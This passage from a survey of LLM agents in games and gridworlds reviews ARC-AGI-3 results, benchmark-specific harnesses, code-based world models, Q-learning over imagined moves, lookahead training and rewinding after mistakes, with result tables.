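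This pattern suggests that discovering the rules and the goal was the hard part of these games, and that planning and execution were comparatively easy after that. Similarly, the leading models solved nearly every Turn On Lights task in OdysseyArena when the prompt included the rules.

The comparison with people counts only actions. This favors models, because a model can think for any length of time before each action, while a person often finds it easier to press a key and see what happens. But GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game finished.

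GPT-6 Astra also kept unusually compact notes. In a game with extendable arms, it wrote plans such as "extend 8 to 3; retract 10 to 2", where 8 and 10 are colours, and it recorded which cell to click for each control. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 had already written equations for reflections in July. A rule in this form is easy to reuse in the next level and to check against the next board. Opus 4.7 had no such rule in ar25. But nobody has published a test that removes these notes, so they may be more a sign of understanding than a cause of it.

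### Harnesses built for the benchmark

Other teams got high scores from existing models by building a harness specifically for these games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, test it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This method scored 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. If a game scored below 80, they reran it with the stronger model and kept the better score, which favours a high result.

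NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 100% is for the public games, while the 30% matches the model's official score on the harder semi-private games, so the real gain is probably smaller.

Scores on the public games are weak evidence. Developers can study these games while they build a harness, and ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

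ARC Prize's competition on Kaggle is a better test, because entrants can't see the games that decide the result and must run open models on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize, for entries up to the end of June. The team let a small model write and run its own code, and found that hand-designed tools made it perform worse. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the competition in December with a score of 72.56%.

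*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with one graphics card and nine hours of computing. The agent tests a guess about the rules with a few actions at a time. It then writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts into files, which remain available when its context fills up.

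The list of rejected guesses is the kind of record that Claude Opus 4.6 failed to keep when it planned routes in LLM-BabyBench. Frieder credits the score to many design and training choices together, so it is unknown how much the files contributed. The model's weights did not change in response to the test games, so everything it learned about a game was in its context and its files.

### What training may have contributed

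In March, ARC Prize argued that language models' reasoning depended on already knowing the domain, and that they were still far from adapting efficiently to new ones. By September, GPT-6 Astra was adapting to unseen games in fewer actions than most people needed. A language model can therefore discover both the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar game.

It is harder to tell how general this skill is. A secret test set stops a model from memorising the games, but not from practising on thousands of similar ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper warns about this, reporting that Gemini 3 used the colour numbering of the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, while solving its puzzles, although the prompt didn't mention that numbering. ARC Prize's account of GPT-6 Astra doesn't cover the model's training, so the published scores could reflect either practice at this type of game or a better general ability to explore.

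The games also have features that make their rules easier to discover. ARC Prize notes that the rules are deterministic and the goals closed-ended, so actions never fail by chance. Reaching a new level confirms that the agent did something right, and an early mistake wastes actions but seldom ruins the rest of the game. The levels are also short. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of the game vc33, whereas a full game of NetHack takes tens of thousands of turns.

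GPT-6 Astra did far worse in the picture-only mazes from *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments*, solving none of the mazes that had an unexplained switch and gate. ARC-AGI-3 supplies each board as text, so poor vision may explain much of the difference. Giving the model the same mazes as text, with the Provider Adapter, would show whether it can also discover rules in another designer's games.

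## Studies that add a simulator, a planner or training

GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness kept a better record of the game, so the old harness evidently lacked something the model needed. Adding other components can show what else a model is missing. For example, if a model fails the key-and-door task alone but solves it with a program that searches for routes, it probably failed because it lacked that search.

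This conclusion doesn't follow if the addition also brings extra information or computation. The programmer may have coded in the rule that keys open doors, or the model may have had a hundred attempts instead of one.

### Separating foresight from extra text

Some agents predict in writing what each possible action would lead to, then score the actions and take the one with the highest score. Researchers usually test such predictions by removing them, but that also removes the text about each action. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) kept the text in place and changed its content. The table shows how often Qwen3.8-27B picked the best of four actions in 1,590 situations from ALFWorld, and how many of 134 full games it completed.

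| Note on each action | Best action chosen | Games completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 81.3% |
| Generic text of the same length | 85.2% | not tested |
| The model's own prediction | 85.2% | 90.3% |
| The model's predictions, swapped between actions | 78.2% | 76.1% |
| What the agent last saw at that place | not reported | 87.3% |
| The true result | 93.8% | 88.8% |

The model's predictions raised success in full games by nine points, apparently mostly by repeating information the agent had already observed. Two thirds of the target objects the model predicted weren't there, and a note that only repeated old observations produced two thirds of the gain. A simpler study could have concluded from the gain that the agent had lacked foresight. The three best results differ by at most four games.

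True results can be misleading too, because they include the contents of unopened drawers, which no world model could predict. When Chen and Chen hid newly revealed contents, the gain in single decisions fell from 8.4 to 2.6 points.

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* gave agents a simulator that was an exact copy of each game or simulated robot task. The agents rarely consulted it, and most models outside the GPT-5 family did slightly worse on average with it than without it. The systems below therefore add a planner that consults the simulator automatically.

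### World models written as code

TheoryCoder, which Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) describe in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, has a language model write the rules of a game and leaves the choice of moves to search programs:

1. People write a few abstract actions for the game, such as "push a box into a hole", with the conditions and effects of each.
2. The agent takes up to ten random actions. GPT-4o reads the results and a description of the game, then writes a Python function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action.
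3. A classical planner puts the abstract actions in an order that reaches the goal.
4. For each abstract action, a second program uses the Python function to try every sequence of one move, then two, and so on, until one has the desired effect.
5. The agent carries out the moves. If the results differ from the predictions, GPT-4o sees both and corrects the function. If that isn't enough, the agent tries other abstract actions to find out more.

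Suppose the prompt for the key-and-door grid doesn't mention that "toggle" requires the key, and GPT-4o writes this rule:

```
if action == "toggle" and ahead == "locked door":
    door = "open"
```

The search then finds an eight-action plan that skips the key: turn left, forward, turn right, toggle, forward, forward, turn right, forward. In the real grid, the door is still locked after the fourth action. GPT-4o receives this mismatch, guesses from general knowledge that the key matters, and changes the rule:

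```
if action == "toggle" and ahead == "locked door" and carrying == "key":
    door = "open"
```

From the starting position, the search now returns the nine-action plan. GPT-4o wrote one rule and corrected it, but never had to put the nine actions in order itself.

The baseline was o1, an early reasoning model that wrote complete plans itself. It had up to six attempts per level and received the results of its failed plans.

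| Game | Levels | Solved by o1 | Solved by TheoryCoder | Model calls, o1 | Model calls, TheoryCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| Push Boulders (mazes with poison) | 4 | 1 | 4 | 19 | 1 |
| BabyAI | 17 | 12 | 17 | 49 | 2 |
| A version of *Baba Is You* | 13 | 8 | 13 | 39 | 7 |

TheoryCoder had hand-written actions that o1 did not. In BabyAI, for example, o1 blocked a doorway with a key, while one of TheoryCoder's actions prevented this mistake by requiring the agent to drop objects away from doors. TheoryCoder's search also did a lot of computation that is not counted in the number of model calls.

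But the hand-written actions can't explain the whole gain. Ahmed and colleagues also ran the search without them on eight levels of Sokoban and Push Boulders. It still found plans for six levels within 500 seconds, while o1 had solved only one.

In the *Baba Is You* game, o1 solved nine levels instead of eight when a second prompt gave it the correct rules and the abstract plan that wins each level, so missing information does not fully explain its failures. The result supports failed plan synthesis as an explanation, because o1 still had to work out the individual moves, although it may also have carried out some plans carelessly.

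### Code for partly hidden worlds

TheoryCoder needs to see the full state. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) presents Pinductor, which learns from partial observations. A language model uses a task description and, in the gridworlds, ten demonstrations to write code for the possible starting states, what actions do, what the agent sees and when it gets a reward.

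Pinductor tests this code by keeping many guesses about the hidden state. It uses the code to update each guess and to predict what the agent will see, then compares the predictions with what the agent saw. The language model then revises the code to fix the worst mismatches. A planner uses the guesses to choose actions, and the language model can revise the code again after each of three practice runs.

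The table compares Pinductor, which uses the language model Qwen 3.6 Plus, with the same model choosing actions directly. The last column shows results for Pinductor's planner with correct hand-written code. Each figure comes from 30 runs.

| Task | Direct, partial view | Direct, full view | Pinductor | Correct code, same planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lava with one safe gap | 10% | 0% | 83% | 90% |
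| Four rooms | 10% | 11% | 80% | 80% |
| Key and locked door | 0% | 0% | 53% | 100% |
| Minesweeper, 4 by 4 | 67% | 83% | 67% | 60% |
| Minesweeper, 6 by 6 | 13% | 63% | 0% | 3% |

The key-and-door task is a larger version of the nine-step example, and the agent sees only 3 by 3 cells at a time. Qwen never solved it when prompted to choose actions directly, even with the full state in the prompt, so hidden information wasn't its only problem. Pinductor's advantage could come partly from its demonstrations and practice runs, because the direct prompts contained only the task description and the history of the current run. The comparison therefore supports using Pinductor as a whole but doesn't show how much its planner contributed.

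In 6 by 6 Minesweeper, the system won only 3% of games even with correct code. There are about 1.9 million possible mine layouts, but the system tracked 80 guesses at the layout and looked one or two moves ahead. Qwen did better when it chose squares directly.

### A jump, then a plateau

Six and colleagues also changed the language model that writes the code:

| Model | Lava | Key and locked door |
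|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 83% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87% | 50% |

They conclude that performance jumps once a model can write a usable simulator and then levels off, though with only three models, the exact shape of the curve is uncertain. On the lava task, the two stronger models had little room to improve because they were already close to the 90% that correct code achieves. On the key-and-door task, correct code wins every time, so they still had plenty of room to improve, and the plateau suggests that a stronger model still didn't write good enough code.

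One wrong rule in a simulator can make every run fail. In a block-stacking task, the gripper stops at the end of the row, but some simulator programs had it reappear at the other end. The gripper never tried to move past the end in the demonstrations, so both rules were consistent with them. Runs with the correct rule succeeded 95% of the time, while all 11 runs with the wrong rule failed. Practice didn't reliably fix the mistake, and in three cases it introduced the mistake into correct code.

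In the lava task, by contrast, half the final programs treated lava as impossible to enter, when in fact entering it ends the run. This error did little harm because a planner avoids lava either way. The wrong gripper rule was more harmful because it made a useless move look like a shortcut, much as the simulated shop in Mao and colleagues' experiment rewarded purchases that the real shop rejected.

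Correct rules were not always enough either. In the four-room task, 40 of 49 first drafts had exactly the right rules for actions, observations and rewards, yet runs with first drafts succeeded only 5% of the time. Six and colleagues blame the planner and the tracking of hidden states, but runs that used both with correct code succeeded 80% of the time. Another possible cause is errors in the code for where the agent and goal might start, which the check of the first drafts didn't cover.

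### Search over imagined moves

MLAQ also has a language model simulate the environment, but stores its predictions as a table instead of writing code. Chai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLM Agents with Zero-Shot Optimal Decision-Making through Q-Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. The language model proposes an action in some state and predicts the result. Separate prompts check both against the rules.
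2. The system stores the state s, action a, reward r and next state s′. It explores promising states further and sometimes asks for an action it hasn't tried.
3. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, updates the value of each stored action:

   Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here α sets the size of the update, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′.
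4. The agent takes the action with the highest value and corrects the table if the real result differs.

On the key-and-door grid, suppose γ is 0.9 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. After enough updates, the last "forward" has a value of 1, the turn before it 0.9, and the opening "turn left" 0.9⁸, or 0.43. Opening with "turn right" adds two turns, so its value is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. The table therefore gives "turn left", the correct first move, the higher value even though the reward comes eight actions later.

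The main test was BlocksWorld, where an agent rearranges stacks of blocks. The table gives the share of tasks solved in the fewest possible steps. RAP is an earlier method that also searches through a language model's predictions.

| Steps needed | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 14% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| RAP | 67% | 76% | 74% | 48% | 17% | 9% |
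| MLAQ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 93% | 90% |

MLAQ did the short tasks first and kept its table, so by the time it reached the 12-step tasks, the table already held about 90% of the transitions it needed. It solved one six-step task without any new predictions by joining parts of five earlier solutions.

In a separate test on eight-step tasks, MLAQ without a table shared between tasks still solved 87% optimally, but used about 379,000 tokens per task instead of 40,000. Without the checks on imagined moves, it solved only 57%, not far above RAP. So sharing the table mainly saved computation, while the search depended on accurate imagined moves. This supports failed plan synthesis as an explanation for the poor results of step-by-step reasoning, but it also shows that searching over unreliable predictions helps little.

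MLAQ's search can use many tokens. In a sorting task for several robot arms, it found an optimal plan 58% of the time when it stopped at the first solution, using about 15,000 tokens per task. When it kept searching, it found one 75% of the time but used about 176,000 tokens per task.

### Training a model to look ahead

Yu and colleagues built lookahead into the model through training, so that it no longer needs an external search when it acts. ProAct's first stage turns search results into examples of good reasoning:

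1. From each position, a tree search plays out several possible futures in the real game, including dead ends.
2. A language model reads these futures, compares them, and chooses a move or goes back.
3. A language model rewrites the comparison as a short explanation of what each move would lead to and why the rejected moves are worse.
4. The model being trained learns to produce the explanation and the move from the position alone.

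The second stage is reinforcement learning. To estimate the value of a move, a program makes it in the real game, continues with up to 1,000 random playouts, and averages their rewards. This gives credit to moves that lead to rewards later, and the playouts are fast because the language model doesn't choose their moves.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 2048, a number-merging game with random new tiles, and on Sokoban. The table's scores for 2048 are in points, and those for Sokoban are the average number of boxes on targets per level. The smaller board and the new symbols did not appear in training.

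| Model | 2048 | 2048, smaller board | Sokoban | Sokoban, new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 721 | 187 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| After the first stage | 3,335 | 429 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| After both stages | 4,504 | 464 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5, no added training | 4,040 | 1,184 | 1.89 | 1.94 |

The trained model beat GPT-5 on the standard 2048 board but scored less than half as much on the smaller one, so some of what it learned was probably specific to the standard game. The Sokoban score of 0.94 overstates the model's ability, because the model trained on the same levels in the second stage.

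The training examples taught the model good moves as well as predictions, and the study had no control trained on the moves without the explanations, so the gains don't establish that the model had lacked lookahead. In Che and colleagues' ALFWorld experiment, training on false predictions helped almost as much as training on true ones. A similar control in this study could show whether the content of the lookahead matters.

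The evidence for the random playouts is mixed too. They improved results on the standard games, but an ordinary reinforcement-learning method without them scored slightly higher on both altered versions of 2048. In Sokoban, random play rarely finishes a level, so averaging many playouts can hide the difference between good and bad moves. ProAct also needs an environment it can reset thousands of times during training, so it cannot learn directly from real purchases or messages.

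### Going back after a mistake

The formula for compounding error assumes that a mistake is permanent. AgentRewind, from Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, makes some mistakes reversible:

1. Before each call to the model, the software saves the agent's context and the files in its workspace.
2. If the agent decides it is stuck, it chooses an earlier save and writes a note about what went wrong.
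3. The software restores both the context and the files, adds the note, and lets the agent continue from there.

The researchers tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After every failed submission, the agent was told the first requirement it hadn't met. A run ended when the same requirement failed five times in a row.

| What the agent does after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
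|---|---|---|
| Continues from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Starts again with notes on past attempts | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Can rewind to any saved point | 87.8% | 51.2% |

Restarting also gives an agent fresh attempts and notes, and it accounts for more than half of each gain. The remaining 8 to 10 points are better evidence that keeping earlier work helps. In one task, GPT-5.4 mini repaired a software library but then ran a tool in the wrong mode, which overwrote six test files. The agent that continued couldn't recreate the files exactly. The agent that restarted lost its repairs each time and failed after 26 restarts. The agent that rewound kept the repairs, recovered the files and finished the task.

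Zhuang and colleagues also removed parts of the system. GPT-5.4's success fell to 65.9% when the software restored the files but left the failed attempt in the context. This drop is consistent with self-conditioning, but the agent may also have been confused because the context described changes that no longer existed. Success was lower than with no rewinding when the software restored only the context (43.9%) or restored both without a note (51.2%).

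In a fairer test of recovery, paired agents continued from the same 50 failed runs. Agents that could rewind to an earlier state succeeded in 15, compared with 4 for agents that could not. This supports the view that unreliable execution is one cause of failure, and that errors matter so much partly because their damage lasts. But 35 runs still failed even with rewinding, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that many faults are in a plan or instruction that rewinding doesn't change.

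Rewinding restores only files in the workspace, so it can't unsend a message or cancel a request to an outside service. The benchmark also somewhat favours rewinding, because its tasks involve many operations that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 computer tasks, rewinding raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%, or by about four tasks.

### Gains for weaker and stronger models

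The table compares gains in success rate and omits ProAct because its results are game scores. The last column gives the share of the baseline's failures that the addition eliminated.

| Addition | Test | Before | After | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheoryCoder's simulator and search | 39 puzzle levels | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Pinductor's simulator and planner | Key and locked door | 0% | 53% | 53% |
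| MLAQ's memory and search | 12-step BlocksWorld | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Rewinding, GPT-5.4 | 82 engineering tasks | 62% | 88% | 68% |
| Rewinding, GPT-5.4 mini | 82 engineering tasks | 34% | 51% | 26% |

The tasks and the amount of help differ across the first three rows, so they don't show which addition is best. The last two rows are comparable, and in them the stronger model benefited more. An agent can rewind well only if it recognises where it went wrong and writes a useful note, and code simulators help only if the model can write them.

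Beyond that point, the benefit of adding a simulator or planner could shrink as models learn to plan well on their own. o1 was a leading reasoning model when TheoryCoder beat it at a version of *Baba Is You*. By August 2026, the best models in Migdal's test solved nearly every level they tried in the commercial game without being given a simulator or planner. They may have used their coding tools to write these programs themselves, in which case they still needed the programs but didn't need researchers to supply them.
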